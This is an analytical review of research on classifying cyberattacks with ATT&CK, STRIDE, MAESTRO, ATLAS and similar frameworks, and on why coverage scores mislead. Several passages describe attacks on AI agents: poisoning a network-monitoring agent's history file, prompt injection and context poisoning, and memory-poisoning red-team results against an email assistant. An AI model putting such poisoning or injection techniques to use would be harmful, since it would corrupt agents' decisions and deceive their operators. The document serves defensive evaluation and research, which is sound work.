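Analysts map written reports of cyberattacks to ATT&CK so that they can compare attacks and write detection rules. Three papers from 2026 measure how well they agree, using Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance). Ryan, Noor and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Open-Source LLMs for Multi-Label ATT&CK Technique Classification on CTI Reports*, labelled sentences from 83 reports. Das, Banik and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Cyber Threat Intelligence Dataset Using STIX 2.1 Entities*, had two researchers check existing mappings. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CTI2TTP*, had trained annotators label 150 reports from scratch. The kappas are similar, but the annotators had different tasks:

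| | Ryan and colleagues | Das and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each person judged | Which of 211 techniques a sentence describes | Whether an existing mapping is supported, partly supported or unsupported | Which techniques a sentence describes |
| What both people judged | Samples of 195 and 98 sentences | 147 mappings in 25 reports | All 150 reports |
| When agreement was measured | After relabelling | Before discussion | Before a third person settled disputes |
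| Kappa | 0.68, averaged over 114 techniques | 0.67, with partial credit for near misses | 0.76 |

The two annotators in Ryan and colleagues' study each labelled about half of the reports and compared their work only on samples. After the first sample, they relabelled 981 sentences involving techniques on which they had agreed poorly. Even then, only 65 of the 114 techniques passed the study's own threshold, a kappa of 0.7.

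The average of 0.68 is also less reliable than it looks, because 27 of the 114 techniques occur exactly once in the collection's 2,076 sentences. Random samples totalling 293 sentences would contain about four of those 27. If neither annotator uses a technique in a sample, observed agreement and chance agreement are both 1, and kappa is undefined (0 ÷ 0). The samples therefore provide little evidence about agreement on rare techniques, which analysts have the least practice with.

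Das and colleagues' reviewers had an easier job because they judged existing mappings and didn't have to look for techniques that the original mapper had missed. Seeing the original answer may also have made them more likely to accept it. Both reviewers called 113 of the 147 mappings supported. Of the 34 that at least one of them doubted, they gave the same verdict on only 19 (56%). After discussion, the team dropped 9 mappings and revised 25, together 23% of the total. The reviewers checked only 25 of the collection's 150 reports, so if the other reports are similar, nearly a quarter of their mappings also need correcting.

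The kappa of 0.76 from Cheng and colleagues is the most informative of the three figures, because two people independently labelled every report. The annotators had passed a qualification test, read a 20-page guide and practised on five reports. They recorded only parent techniques, so they never had to choose between sub-techniques. The higher kappa may not be due to the training, because the studies also differed in their reports, annotators and methods of calculating kappa. To measure the effect of the guide, researchers would have to give the same reports to similar annotators with and without it.

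### Why analysts disagree

Some disagreements between analysts come from how the reports are written. A report may say that attackers took data out of a network without saying how. One analyst may then label the sentence with the most likely technique, while another leaves it unlabelled because it names only a goal. A report may also describe only the effect of a technique, such as malware that returns after a restart, so the analyst has to infer the technique. Das and colleagues add that security companies use different terms for the same behaviour.

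Other disagreements come from the matrix. Cheng and colleagues point out that some techniques have closely related meanings, especially under Discovery and Defense Evasion, and that no labelling method can remove ambiguity in the definitions. Technique names can also be misleading. In one sentence from Ryan and colleagues' collection, an attacker "staged a ransomware binary" on each computer. The annotators filed it under Ingress Tool Transfer, which covers bringing tools into a network, but a language model labelled it Data Staged, which covers gathering data before stealing it.

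Sentences that describe several actions are also hard to label. In Cheng and colleagues' study, annotators disagreed over which technique was the main one when a sentence described, for example, stealing a password and then using it to reach another machine. In Ryan and colleagues' collection, 40% of the labelled sentences have two or more techniques.

These causes have different remedies. An annotation guide can require people to record every action in a sentence and set how much they may infer. Only MITRE can separate overlapping definitions, and only the people who investigate an attack can supply the missing details.

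None of the three kappas applies to ATLAS or to OWASP's agentic list, but the same problems are likely to arise there, since ATLAS lists some techniques under several tactics and OWASP's categories overlap. ATLAS has fewer than half as many techniques as ATT&CK, which should make choosing a technique easier, but reports on agents often lack the details an analyst needs. A useful agreement study would have several analysts independently classify the same agent incidents in each framework, with "none of these" as an option. It would report agreement separately for tactics and techniques, because disagreeing only about the tactic is a different problem from disagreeing about what happened.

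### Language models as analysts

Language models can label reports faster than people can, and researchers have begun to measure how accurately they do it. Ryan and colleagues tested seven open models on their labelled sentences, using the F1 score, which is high only if a model finds most of the right techniques and adds few wrong ones. Without access to MITRE's definitions, the best model scored 0.22 out of 1. A model that could look them up scored 0.32. The models tested, which include Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-V2.5, are well behind today's best, so these scores aren't the limit of what AI can do.

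Cheng and colleagues report much higher scores. Their system first lists every action in a report and finds the sentences that support each one. It then proposes five techniques for each action and checks them against MITRE's definitions. It scored 87% with GPT-4o, compared with 58% when the same model reasoned through the report in one pass. The system scored between 58% and 71% with five other models, and one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did better without it.

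Part of the gap between the two papers comes from the scoring. Ryan and colleagues score every sentence, whereas Cheng and colleagues score the set of techniques for the whole report. If a technique appears in ten sentences, a model is tested on it ten times under the first rule but only has to find it once under the second. No analyst used the models' answers in either test, so the scores don't measure whether a model's help improves an analyst's work.

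Models may be more immediately useful for checking. In Das and colleagues' study, one model, Qwen3.6 27B, agreed with the final human verdicts at a kappa of 0.80, higher than the 0.67 between the two reviewers. But the reviewers had settled those final verdicts together, so the model was measured against a less noisy standard than the reviewers were when compared with each other. Das and colleagues still recommend expert review.

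Agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between a model and a person, because models trained on much of the same text can make the same mistake. *Multi-LLM Consensus Framework for Evaluating Banking-Sector NIDS Dataset Coverage* (Khanom, Khan and colleagues, 2026) used four models to judge whether network monitoring could detect each of 210 ATT&CK techniques. At least three models gave the same answer for 189 techniques. Experts settled the other 21, but the 189 agreed answers needed checking too.

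### Experiments with STRIDE

People can classify attacks consistently and still overlook most of the threats to a new system. Researchers have tested whether people using STRIDE overlook threats, mainly with students analysing ordinary software.

Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, in *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, observed 57 master's students over three years of a university course. In the main part of the study, 41 students in ten teams analysed an online newspaper publishing system that had no security controls yet. Each team drew a diagram of how data moved through the system, went through Microsoft's catalogue of threats for each part, and wrote up the threats it found. Two experts marked the results using two measures:

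correctness = correct threats ÷ all threats reported

completeness = correct threats ÷ (correct threats + missed threats)

The average team worked for 25.1 person-hours and reported 21.1 correct threats and 4.9 wrong ones, but missed 38.7. Averaged over the teams, 81% of the threats a team reported were correct, and a team found 36% of the threats it should have found. One team raised the latter average by finding 53 of 55 threats, while eight of the other nine found fewer than 40%. Teams that spent more time didn't find more correct threats, though ten teams are too few to rule out a link.

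The experts counted a threat as correct only if it matched an entry in Microsoft's catalogue, and they counted any relevant entry a team hadn't used as missed. The completeness score therefore measures how much of STRIDE's own catalogue the students applied. A team that found a real threat missing from the catalogue would have received no credit for it, so the study can't detect gaps in STRIDE itself.

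Tuma and Scandariato (2018), in *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, ran a controlled experiment with 110 master's students. They randomly formed 27 teams and assigned each to either the per-element version of STRIDE, in which analysts examine one component at a time, or the per-interaction version, in which they examine each exchange between two components. In a supervised four-hour session, the teams analysed a home monitoring system with sensors, a gateway and a cloud service.

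| Team average | Per element (14 teams) | Per interaction (13 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct threats | 14.3 | 11.6 |
| Wrong threats | 14.2 | 15.0 |
| Missed threats | 8.8 | 11.8 |
| Correctness | 60% | 60% |
| Completeness | 62% | 49% |
| Hours spent | 3.5 | 3.95 |
| Correct threats per hour | 4.35 | 3.27 |

Tuma and Scandariato tested for differences in correctness, completeness and productivity between two STRIDE variants. Only the difference in completeness was statistically significant (p = 0.028). A cautious threshold for three tests would be about 0.017 (0.05 ÷ 3), so this result is only suggestive. *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants* (2022) repeated the comparison with 45 students but measured only productivity and correctness, so it could not confirm the difference in completeness.

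The first student study found 1.8 correct threats per hour of one person's work. The second found up to 4.35 per hour, but this appears to count clock time for a whole team of about four, which works out to about one threat per person per hour. A company that used the higher figure to budget each person's hours would allow far too little time.

*Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, reports two industrial case studies with professionals. The studies compared STRIDE with eSTRIDE, a version in which analysts consider risk at the start instead of ranking the threats at the end. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with both methods, but found twice as many high-priority ones with eSTRIDE. Their security expertise had only a small effect on the results, which is mildly reassuring about the use of students in the other experiments.

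Classroom studies also leave out much of what makes threat modelling hard in the workplace. *Human Aspect of Threat Analysis* (2022) describes an earlier case study that found 21 challenges for teams adopting Microsoft's method, particularly teams that change their software in short cycles. Agents may add another challenge, because a diagram drawn in advance can't show every path an agent's data may take.

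None of these experiments had a group that worked without a framework, so they can't show how many threats people found only because of STRIDE. An unaided team might have found the same ones. The experiments do show that one version of STRIDE may work better than another, and that beginners miss many threats with either.

### MAESTRO on a network-monitoring agent

Zambare, Thanikella and Liu published an application of MAESTRO, the seven-layer model, in August 2025. Their paper, *Securing Agentic AI*, shares its main title with the separate paper that introduced ATFAA. They built an agent that captures network traffic, looks for signs of attack and reports to a dashboard. They then listed ten threats, assigned each to a main layer and scored it:

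risk = likelihood × impact × exploitability

Each factor runs from 1 to 3, so the highest possible risk is 27. Only resource exhaustion, in which an attacker overloads the agent, received that score. Zambare and colleagues tested two of the ten threats:

- **Resource exhaustion.** They replayed recorded attack traffic at 10,000 packets per second. The dashboard normally updated every 7 to 8 seconds, and the interval grew to more than 13 seconds. (One passage describes this as a roughly 13-fold increase, but it is less than double.)
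- **Knowledge base poisoning.** They added 20 false records of serious attacks to the file in which the agent stores its history. The agent concluded that it was under heavy threat and recorded traffic for much longer, which produced huge files and slowed its analysis.

The second test is more interesting for agents because false memories changed the agent's decisions without any change to its code. But the researchers edited the memory file themselves, so the test doesn't show how an attacker would gain access to it.

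Zambare and colleagues conclude that their findings verify MAESTRO's usefulness. The tests support the claim that two of the listed threats can harm this agent, but they don't show that an analyst needed MAESTRO to identify those threats. Both fit existing STRIDE categories (denial of service and tampering), so an analyst who applied STRIDE to this agent might well have found them too. Zambare and colleagues argue that STRIDE is inadequate for agents, but they didn't apply it to their own agent.

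Their results also suggest that people may not be able to apply the layers consistently. Memory manipulation, supply chain compromise and multi-agent exploitation each have a different main layer in the paper's risk table than in its first table of threats and layers. The poisoned history file could also count as memory manipulation, since the paper's example of that threat is an altered alert history. Separate teams may well disagree more than this one team's two tables do.

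The scores have a similar problem, in that the published ranking stayed the same even though the test gave a good reason to revise it. Knowledge base poisoning has a risk of 9, tied for the lowest of the ten, because the team rated it hard to exploit. After the test, the paper describes the same attack as low-effort and high-impact. Raising its exploitability from 1 to 3 would triple the risk to 27 and tie it with resource exhaustion for the highest.

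### ASTRIDE's before-and-after examples

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) automates threat modelling for agents. It adds a seventh category to STRIDE, "AI Agent-Specific Attacks", which includes prompt injection, context poisoning and unsafe use of tools. Three models that can read images examine a diagram of the system and list threats, and a fourth combines their lists.

Bandara and colleagues trained the image-reading models on about 1,200 computer-generated diagrams with labelled threats. Before training, one model identified only prompt injection in an example diagram. Afterwards, it also listed context poisoning and unsafe tool use, and suggested defences. A second model improved similarly.

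These examples show that training changed the models' answers, which is expected because the training diagrams were labelled with these threats. The fourth model's instructions also list the main agent-specific threats to look for. A longer list of threats isn't necessarily better. In the 2018 STRIDE study, about two in five of the distinct threats that teams reported were wrong.

Bandara and colleagues set aside about 200 diagrams, a sixth of the total, for testing. They could have used these to measure correctness and completeness, but the published evaluation consists of training curves and example outputs. The curves suggest some overfitting, as they acknowledge, so the models may do worse on unfamiliar diagrams. No human analysts took part, and nobody ran plain STRIDE or another framework on the same diagrams. The claims that ASTRIDE "significantly improves the accuracy" of threat identification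 and reduces the need for experts therefore go well beyond the evidence.

### A trial that would compare frameworks

The MAESTRO study, like MATRA's analysis of OpenClaw, applies one method to one system. Knowledgeable people will find some threats with almost any organised method when they apply it to an agent with memory and tools. To show that one framework helps people find more threats than another, researchers would need to have similar people analyse the same agent with each framework.

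The organisers could build an assistant that answers support emails, remembers customers and can change bookings. They would plant perhaps 20 weaknesses and confirm each one by exploiting it or, for accidental failures, triggering it. Participants would receive the design documents but not the list of weaknesses.

If the organisers chose the weaknesses from OWASP's list, teams using that list would have an unfair advantage. It would be better to take them from incidents and test results published after all the frameworks in the trial. The set should include failures that involve no attacker and weaknesses that appear only when two components interact.

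The organisers would then randomly assign teams, balanced for experience, to ATLAS, the OWASP agentic list, MAESTRO, STRIDE or no framework. Every team would get the same amount of training and time. The group without a framework would spend its training on how agents work and fail, so that a framework would not appear to help simply because its users had learned more about agents. Further groups could use the same frameworks with a language model's help, to test the model's effect separately from the framework's.

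Once telltale terms such as "ASI06" or "layer 3" have been removed, two people who don't know which framework a team used should mark each report, and the organisers should publish how often the two markers agree. Suppose a team reports 30 threats, of which 10 match the hidden list of 20, 8 are real weaknesses that the organisers hadn't planted, and 12 are wrong. Completeness is 10 ÷ 20 = 50%, and correctness is (10 + 8) ÷ 30 = 60%. The trial should also report the time taken and the share of serious weaknesses found, because eSTRIDE's advantage was in finding serious weaknesses.

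The main obstacle is the number of teams. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

n = 15.7 × s² ÷ d²

teams, where d is the difference in completeness and s is its standard deviation, which measures how much teams within a group vary. The two versions of STRIDE differed by 13 percentage points. In Scandariato and colleagues' main study, the standard deviation was about 25 points, or 14 without the exceptional team. Those figures give about 58 and 18 teams per group, so a trial with five groups would need between 90 and 290 teams. A trial of two frameworks would be much cheaper, and detecting a difference twice as large takes only a quarter as many teams.

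The organisers could also test whether the reports lead to fixes by giving them to developers, letting the developers change the agent and then having a red team attack each version. A framework that finds slightly fewer weaknesses could still leave the agent safer if developers understand its reports well enough to act on them. Jawad, Assal and Jaskolka interviewed 15 people, mostly software engineers and security experts, about what they need from the reports that threat-modelling tools generate.

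## Coverage scores for frameworks and products

Calculating a coverage score takes much less work than running a trial to compare frameworks, because the score requires only documents, while a trial would need dozens of teams. Vendors advertise coverage scores, and researchers use them to rank frameworks. But changing the list of threats or the scoring rule can change a score a great deal, even if security stays the same.

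### The effect of granularity

Suppose a security product covers 10 of the 20 techniques on a list, for a score of 50%. The list's editors then split five of the covered techniques into four sub-techniques each, and the product covers only one of the four in each case. The list now has 15 + 20 = 35 entries. The product covers five of the unsplit techniques and five of the sub-techniques, so its score falls to 10 ÷ 35, or 29%, even though it detects the same attacks as before.

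Splitting can also raise a score. If the product had covered all four sub-techniques each time, it would have 25 of 35 entries, or 71%. When editors split one covered technique into k parts and the product covers m of them, the score rises if

(m − 1) ÷ (k − 1) > old score

When the old score is 50% and there are four parts, the product's score rises if it covers three or four of them and falls if it covers one or two.

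The finer list shows that the product was weak on five techniques, but the 29% score also gives those techniques extra weight. Because the editors divided them, they now supply 20 of the 35 entries and count for more than half of the score. One remedy is to weight every original technique equally and give partial credit for the parts covered. The score is then (5 × 1 + 5 × 0.25) ÷ 20, or 31%.

Marketing claims about coverage have depended on whether steps or substeps are counted. MITRE tests endpoint detection products, which watch computers for signs of attack, by re-enacting the methods of known groups. Shen, Li and colleagues (2024) report in *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* that CrowdStrike claimed 100% coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Those steps consisted of 174 substeps, of which CrowdStrike's product missed 22 and recorded another 88 without raising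 an alarm. It therefore picked up 87% of the substeps and raised an alarm for 37%.

### Sixteen frameworks against 193 threats

*Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 security and governance frameworks against 193 threats to multi-agent systems. For each threat, a framework received 1 for minimal guidance, 2 for moderate or indirect coverage and 3 for a direct and specific mitigation. A score of at least 2 counted as coverage.

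The table shows five of the 16. The column for scores of 3 is partly calculated from the paper's other figures.

| Framework | Covered (score of 2 or 3) | Score of 3 only |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP's agentic initiative | 65.3% | 14.5% |
| US Defense Department's generative AI toolkit | 62.2% | 4.7% |
| ATFAA with its defences, SHIELD | 62.2% | 3.1% |
| MITRE ATLAS | 52.8% | 9.8% |
| US Government Accountability Office's AI framework | 40.9% | 0% |

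The coverage scores depend heavily on the threshold of 2. The Government Accountability Office published its framework in 2021 to help auditors check how federal agencies use AI. It contains no specific technical controls, as Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, yet by their rule it covers two fifths of the threats to multi-agent systems. With a threshold of 3, the GAO framework's coverage is zero, OWASP's falls to less than a quarter of its headline figure, and ATLAS moves from fourth place to second. The appropriate threshold depends on who is using the scores. A manager looking for topics to discuss might accept indirect guidance, but an engineer who has to stop an attack needs something more specific.

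### Who chose the threats

To build the list, Nguyen and colleagues wrote a long technical description of multi-agent systems and had a generative AI model search it for threats, which produced about 1,700 candidates. One professional with an NVIDIA certification in agentic AI did what the paper calls an initial expert review, and the team revised or removed threats that were redundant, inaccurate or out of scope. The abstract describes the threats as "validated by domain experts", but the method section describes only this one reviewer.

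One reviewer can catch obvious mistakes, but a second might have kept a different set of threats. Scoring 16 frameworks against 193 threats also takes 3,088 judgements, and Nguyen and colleagues don't report how many people made them or how often those people agreed.

The list contains plausible threats rather than observed attacks. For example, it includes a monitoring dashboard that works poorly with screen readers, which prevents some operators from properly supervising their agents. That would be a real fault, but there is little reason to include it in a catalogue of attackers' techniques. MITRE adds a technique to ATLAS only after someone has carried it out, so scoring ATLAS against a list of imagined threats puts it at a disadvantage.

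Coverage scores also depend on how the threats are grouped. Each of the 193 items is a group of narrower threats. The group on cost and economic denial of service contains at least 35 and the group on manipulating confidence scores contains three, but each counts as one item. A score of 2 for the larger group doesn't show how many of its threats the framework addresses. The nine categories also differ in size. Data leakage, non-determinism and trust exploitation have 34 items each and together make up 53% of the list. Injection has only seven, so a framework that fully covered injection and nothing else would score under 4%.

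Nguyen and colleagues left out risks already documented for single agents. This makes sense in a study of multi-agent systems, but it removes much of what ATLAS covers well. The 52.8% therefore applies only to the remaining risks, and ATLAS's coverage of all agent threats may well be higher.

Nguyen and colleagues cite the spring 2025 release of ATLAS, which predates most of ATLAS's agent techniques, while OWASP's agentic Top 10 dates from December 2025. They also score OWASP's initiative as a set of five documents, which includes design advice and security controls as well as the Top 10. So the gap of 12.5 percentage points doesn't show that a team using the Top 10 alone would be better prepared than one using the current ATLAS.

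### A contradiction in the abstract

Nguyen and colleagues also write in the abstract that no framework covers a majority of any single category. This is impossible under the rule that produced the totals, because OWASP's initiative covers 65.3% of the whole list and so must cover more than half of at least one category.

The category averages also contradict the statement. OWASP's initiative averages 2.16 on identity and provenance, and ATLAS averages 2.09 on trust exploitation. The maximum score is 3, so a framework that scored 1 on at least half of the threats in a category could average no more than 2. An average above 2 therefore means that the framework covers more than half of the category.

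The intended claim is probably the one in a chart caption, which is about the average of all 16 frameworks. No category reaches an average of 1.6, which Nguyen and colleagues treat as the point where most frameworks provide meaningful coverage. That threshold is only a rough guide. If nine of the 16 frameworks scored 2 on every threat in a category and the other seven scored 1, most frameworks would cover the category, but the average would be only 1.56. The totals are still usable, but the sentence in the abstract is unreliable.

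The gaps in coverage may be more useful than the ranking. Non-determinism, where an agent may behave differently when given the same task twice, has the lowest average score (1.23), followed by data leakage (1.34). Five items score 1 in every framework. Three of these involve two specialised planning methods, but another, "Other Multi-Agent Trust Exploitation Risks", is a catch-all category that no framework could be expected to address by name.

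### Circular validation

Some authors validate their own framework with a coverage table. *Securing Agentic AI Systems* (Arora and Hastings, 2025) proposes MAAIS, which has seven layers of defence: infrastructure, data, models, agent execution, accountability, user access and monitoring. To validate it, Arora and Hastings listed 12 ATLAS tactics and named one or two layers that address each. For example, they matched Execution to the agent execution layer and Reconnaissance to the monitoring layer. They conclude that this mapping helps confirm that the design effectively addresses attackers' tactics.

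This test is circular, because the only evidence that a layer addresses a tactic is its designers' judgement. A framework with a single, vaguely defined security layer would also have passed. The designers didn't attack a system protected by MAAIS or ask outsiders to do the matching.

Scoring coverage by whole tactics also makes a match almost certain. For example, Reconnaissance in ATLAS includes reading a company's research papers, which leaves no trace in the agent's logs. The monitoring layer can't detect this, but the table still lists Reconnaissance as addressed.

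The table is also incomplete, covering only 12 of the 16 tactics (75%) that ATLAS had by the time the paper appeared. The four it omits include AI Model Access and AI Attack Staging, the tactics specific to AI. Arora and Hastings could easily have assigned both to their model layer, but adding two more rows of this kind wouldn't have made the test any harder to pass.

The MAAIS paper calls the mapping a "preliminary exercise", which is fair. MAAIS could be properly tested in two ways, either of which could produce evidence against it. People outside the project could take the list of controls and look for ATLAS techniques that none of them would stop. A red team could then attack the same agent with and without the controls.

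Comparisons with rival products can have a similar flaw. *MCPThreatHive* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) presents a platform that collects and classifies threats to software using MCP, the standard for connecting models to tools. The paper identifies three gaps in existing security products, all of which its platform fills. One gap is that no existing product classifies threats under several frameworks at once, including MCP-38, the list on which the platform is built. A product designed around another list would fail that criterion however well it detected attacks.

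### What endpoint products claim to cover

ATT&CK has a longer record of use, and researchers have compared coverage claims with what products contain. *How does Endpoint Detection use the MITRE ATT&CK Framework?* (Virkud, Inam and colleagues, 2024) examined the detection rules of three commercial products from October 2022. Each rule describes a suspicious event, such as someone using a Windows utility to erase logs, and the vendor labels it with one or more ATT&CK techniques. The matrix then had 191 techniques, and the study ignored sub-techniques.

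| Product | Rules | Techniques with at least one rule | With high-risk rules only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon Black | 867 | 105 (55%) | No risk score available |
| Splunk | 911 | 100 (52%) | 25% |
| Elastic | 473 | 92 (48%) | 26% |

The last column matters because analysts tend to look at high-risk alerts first. Vendors set the risk scores themselves, so the column shows how much of the claimed coverage they consider important, but not how much of it works. The halving may not be typical. Carbon Black rates its rules only by severity (the damage an attack could do), and its coverage falls only to 46% when low- and medium-severity rules are left out.

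A technique counts as covered whether it has one rule or a hundred. Carbon Black has 142 rules for a single technique, in which attackers run malicious code through trusted system programs. In each product, 10% to 13% of techniques have exactly one rule. Some rules also count towards several techniques, and one Splunk rule has six technique labels. A vendor could therefore raise its coverage by adding labels to existing rules, without detecting anything new.

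### Whether full coverage is possible

Of the 191 techniques, 53 had no rule in any of the three products. Virkud and colleagues read MITRE's descriptions of these techniques and looked for reasons, sometimes finding more than one:

- For 21 techniques, the suggested way of detecting them works poorly. MITRE itself acknowledges this for 14.
- Thirteen techniques target systems other than the computers that the product watches, such as cloud servers.
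- Nine depend on which applications the customer uses.
- Nine have detection advice too vague to turn into a rule.
- Eight happen on other people's systems, for instance when an attacker studies a company's social media.

The remaining reasons each applied to four techniques or fewer, and two techniques had no apparent reason.

An endpoint product can't cover all of ATT&CK, because some attacker activity happens outside the computers it monitors. But the limit is higher than the 48% to 55% that vendors reached. Sigma, a set of rules written by volunteers, covered 151 techniques (79%), while the three commercial products together covered 138. Sigma therefore has rules for at least 13 of the 53 techniques that none of the commercial products covered. Virkud and colleagues analysed Sigma separately because volunteers' rules may not go through uniform quality checks. Sigma's coverage also falls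 when only its more critical rules are counted.

A vendor that pursued 100% coverage could make its product worse. Rules for activities that look like ordinary work would produce false alarms, and analysts dealing with those alarms might miss a real attack.

### Different labels for the same events

Virkud and colleagues also compared how the products labelled the same threats. They found 37 threats, including malware, software flaws and criminal groups, that at least two products named in their rules. For 19 of the 37 (51%), no two products shared a technique label. The labels matched completely for only one threat. Overall, products agreed on 37 of 296 labels, or 12.5%.

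These figures overstate how often products disagree about the same behaviour, because a criminal group does many things and two products may be designed to detect different ones. Virkud and colleagues show that such disagreements occur but don't give a rate for them.

In one case, Elastic and Splunk had almost identical rules for suspicious use of *nslookup*, a program that looks up internet addresses. Elastic labelled this activity Command and Control, while Splunk labelled it Exfiltration. An analyst would therefore conclude that the attacker was directing the computer if they used Elastic, or stealing data if they used Splunk. In another case, a single command would trigger rules in all three products. Elastic and Carbon Black labelled it as tampering with access permissions, while Splunk labelled it as misuse of the command line and of system services.

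Both labels are reasonable in each case, but the inconsistency is a serious problem for coverage scores, because two products that detect the same event receive credit for different cells. A company might then buy the second product to fill an apparent gap, even though the first already detects the event. A MITRE employee told the researchers that such diversity might be a good thing, which may be true for an experienced analyst trying to explain an incident.

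Some buyers mistake coverage scores for measures of security. A firm that assesses companies' cyber risk told Virkud and colleagues that its customers take 90% coverage of ATT&CK to mean "90% secure".

### One technique in two rounds of tests

MITRE's product evaluations are better evidence than vendors' labels, because the products face working attacks. Shen, Li and colleagues analysed the four rounds from 2018 to 2022, in which 37 vendors took part. They define a technique's visibility as

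visibility = substeps that products recorded ÷ all substeps using the technique

The technique Archive Collected Data covers packing up stolen files before sending them out. Every product recorded it in the 2020 round, which imitated the groups Carbanak and FIN7. In the 2022 round, which imitated Wizard Spider and Sandworm, only one product in 30 recorded it, a visibility of 3.3%. Average visibility was about 80% in both rounds, so the average did not show this drop.

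Most vendors' visibility improved between the rounds, so the products hadn't become worse overall. Shen, Li and colleagues conclude that attackers can carry out the same technique by such different procedures that detecting one is weak evidence of detecting another, and they recommend measuring coverage in smaller units. Their explanation is the most likely one, although they didn't test it by running both procedures against the same version of a product. A result of one in 30 also suggests that the technique appeared in only one substep of the later round, in which case its score depends entirely on the procedure used there.

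A product may record an attack without stopping it. In one test, the attacker emailed a Word document that downloaded and ran malicious code. By the time the code ran, 19 of the 22 products had blocked the attack. The other three blocked it later or not at all, although they had recorded the connected steps.

Which product ranks higher can also depend on whether a buyer compares visibility or alarms. Shen, Li and colleagues measure alarms as a share of the substeps visible to a product, not of all substeps. In the 2020 round, FireEye had lower visibility than CrowdStrike (78% of substeps against 87%) but raised alarms for 90% of the substeps visible to it, against 46% for CrowdStrike. (The substep counts above imply 42% for CrowdStrike, a small discrepancy in the paper.) As a share of all substeps, FireEye raised alarms for about 71% and CrowdStrike for about 40%.

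MITRE changed its scoring between rounds as well. The first round had six categories of detection and the 2022 round had five, with different names. In 2022, MITRE also began recording only the most informative detection of each step instead of counting several. Part of any trend over the four rounds may come from these scoring changes.

The published results also omit the number of false alarms. A product that raised an alarm for every event would detect the whole attack but be useless. Without the false alarm count, nobody can tell how much of a high score comes from good detection and how much from oversensitive rules.

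### Uneven detection guidance

A high total score can also hide poor coverage of one stage of an attack. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (Rahi, Siddika and colleagues, 2026) examined 333 ATT&CK techniques used by 44 groups, malware families and campaigns that targeted healthcare. ATT&CK offered guidance on detecting 294 of them, or 88.3%, but the amount of support varied widely. The table gives the average number of data sources per technique, meaning types of record, such as network traffic, where a defender could look for signs of it.

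| Tactic | Data sources per technique |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 0.67 |
| Resource Development | 1.59 |
| Impact | 4.45 |
| Exfiltration | 5.0 |

A hospital that relied on the 88.3% might expect similar help at every stage of an attack but find almost none at the earliest ones. However, the number of data sources is only a rough measure of quality, since one good source can be more useful than five poor ones. The figures for early stages are also low partly because attackers do much of their research and preparation outside the hospital's network, where it has no records to check.

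Rahi and colleagues go further and argue that guidance is weakest where attackers now concentrate. Their evidence is thin. No Reconnaissance technique reached either of their top two priority levels, which depend mainly on how many attackers use a technique. They attribute the low rankings to under-reporting, because early steps leave few traces. They may be right, but missing reports aren't evidence that attackers are concentrating on those steps.

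The study also uses version 15.1 of ATT&CK and identifies Defense Evasion as the leading tactic. MITRE had split that tactic in two by the time the study appeared in August 2026. A hospital applying the results to the current matrix would first have to sort the techniques again.

Rahi and colleagues extend their results to hospital AI with a crosswalk, a table that matches ATT&CK techniques to ATLAS. MITRE publishes 33 such matches. For the rest of the 333 techniques, they inferred matches at the level of tactics and labelled them as their own, so at least 90% of the crosswalk is inferred. It can help identify where to look for attacks on hospital AI, but it doesn't show that the same techniques work there.

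### Which lessons apply to agents

None of the three ATT&CK studies tested a product that protects AI agents, but some of their lessons still apply because they follow from how coverage scores work. Splitting techniques changes the score on any list, and generous labelling can fill cells in ATLAS as easily as in ATT&CK. Monitoring tools for agents also cannot detect some ATLAS techniques, such as an attacker reading research papers, so none could accurately claim 100% coverage.

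The red-team tests showed that the gap between a technique and its procedures also exists for agents. Some prompt injection strategies in Dziemian and colleagues' competition worked more often than others, and Bryan and colleagues more than doubled the success rate of their memory poisoning attack by changing one instruction to the email assistant. A vendor whose product blocked one version of either attack could claim coverage of the whole cell. This is conjecture, but the problem may be worse for agents than for ordinary computers because rewording a sentence is easier than rewriting malware.

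The percentages don't transfer to ATLAS, which is a smaller and newer matrix. There is no good reason to assume that agent security products cover about half of it, that their coverage halves when only high-risk rules count, or that they share one label in eight.

It is also unknown whether detection of early stages will be as weak for agents. An agent's operator could have one advantage over a hospital, because prompt injection has to enter the model's context and the operator can record everything that enters it. But the record is useful only if a person or a program recognises the injected instruction in it.

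### What a usable score must publish

Five pieces of information would let readers interpret a score and repeat the calculation:

| Information | What to publish | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Reference list | Every item, who chose it and what they left out | Reading 52.8% of multi-agent threats as 52.8% of all agent threats |
| Version | The release of the list and of the framework or product | Comparing ATLAS from spring 2025 with an OWASP list from December 2025 as if both were current |
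| Granularity | The number of techniques and sub-techniques, and the weight of each | Reporting 100% of 20 steps when the product missed 22 of 174 substeps |
| Scoring rule | What counts as covered, who decided and how often two scorers agreed | Treating indirect guidance as a working defence |
| Tested procedures | Each attack, the number of attempts, the product's settings, the results and the false alarms | Treating one detected procedure as the whole technique |

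An invented example shows why a single percentage isn't enough. A vendor selects 40 techniques from ATLAS for a tool that monitors agents, and the tool has rules for 30 of them. The vendor tests 20 of those 30, using three procedures for each technique. The tool detects all three procedures for 8 techniques and only one for the other 12.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Techniques with a rule | 30 of 40 (75%) |
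| Techniques with at least one detected procedure | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Techniques with every tested procedure detected | 8 of 40 (20%) |
| Procedures detected | 36 of 60 (60%) |

All four figures are correct, and the vendor would probably advertise the first, but a buyer would learn more from the list of 24 missed procedures. The vendor should also separate techniques it hasn't tested from those the tool can't observe, because more testing could fill the gaps for untested techniques, but a buyer would need a different product to cover the rest.

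A framework raises no alarms that could be counted, so its coverage score can show only whether it mentions a threat or recommends a specific defence against it. Testing whether the defences work requires a red team to attack an agent with and without the framework's guidance applied.

When a new version of the list is released, a vendor should score the product on both the old list and the new one. If the product still scores 50% on the old list but only 29% on the new one, customers can see that the score fell because the list changed.
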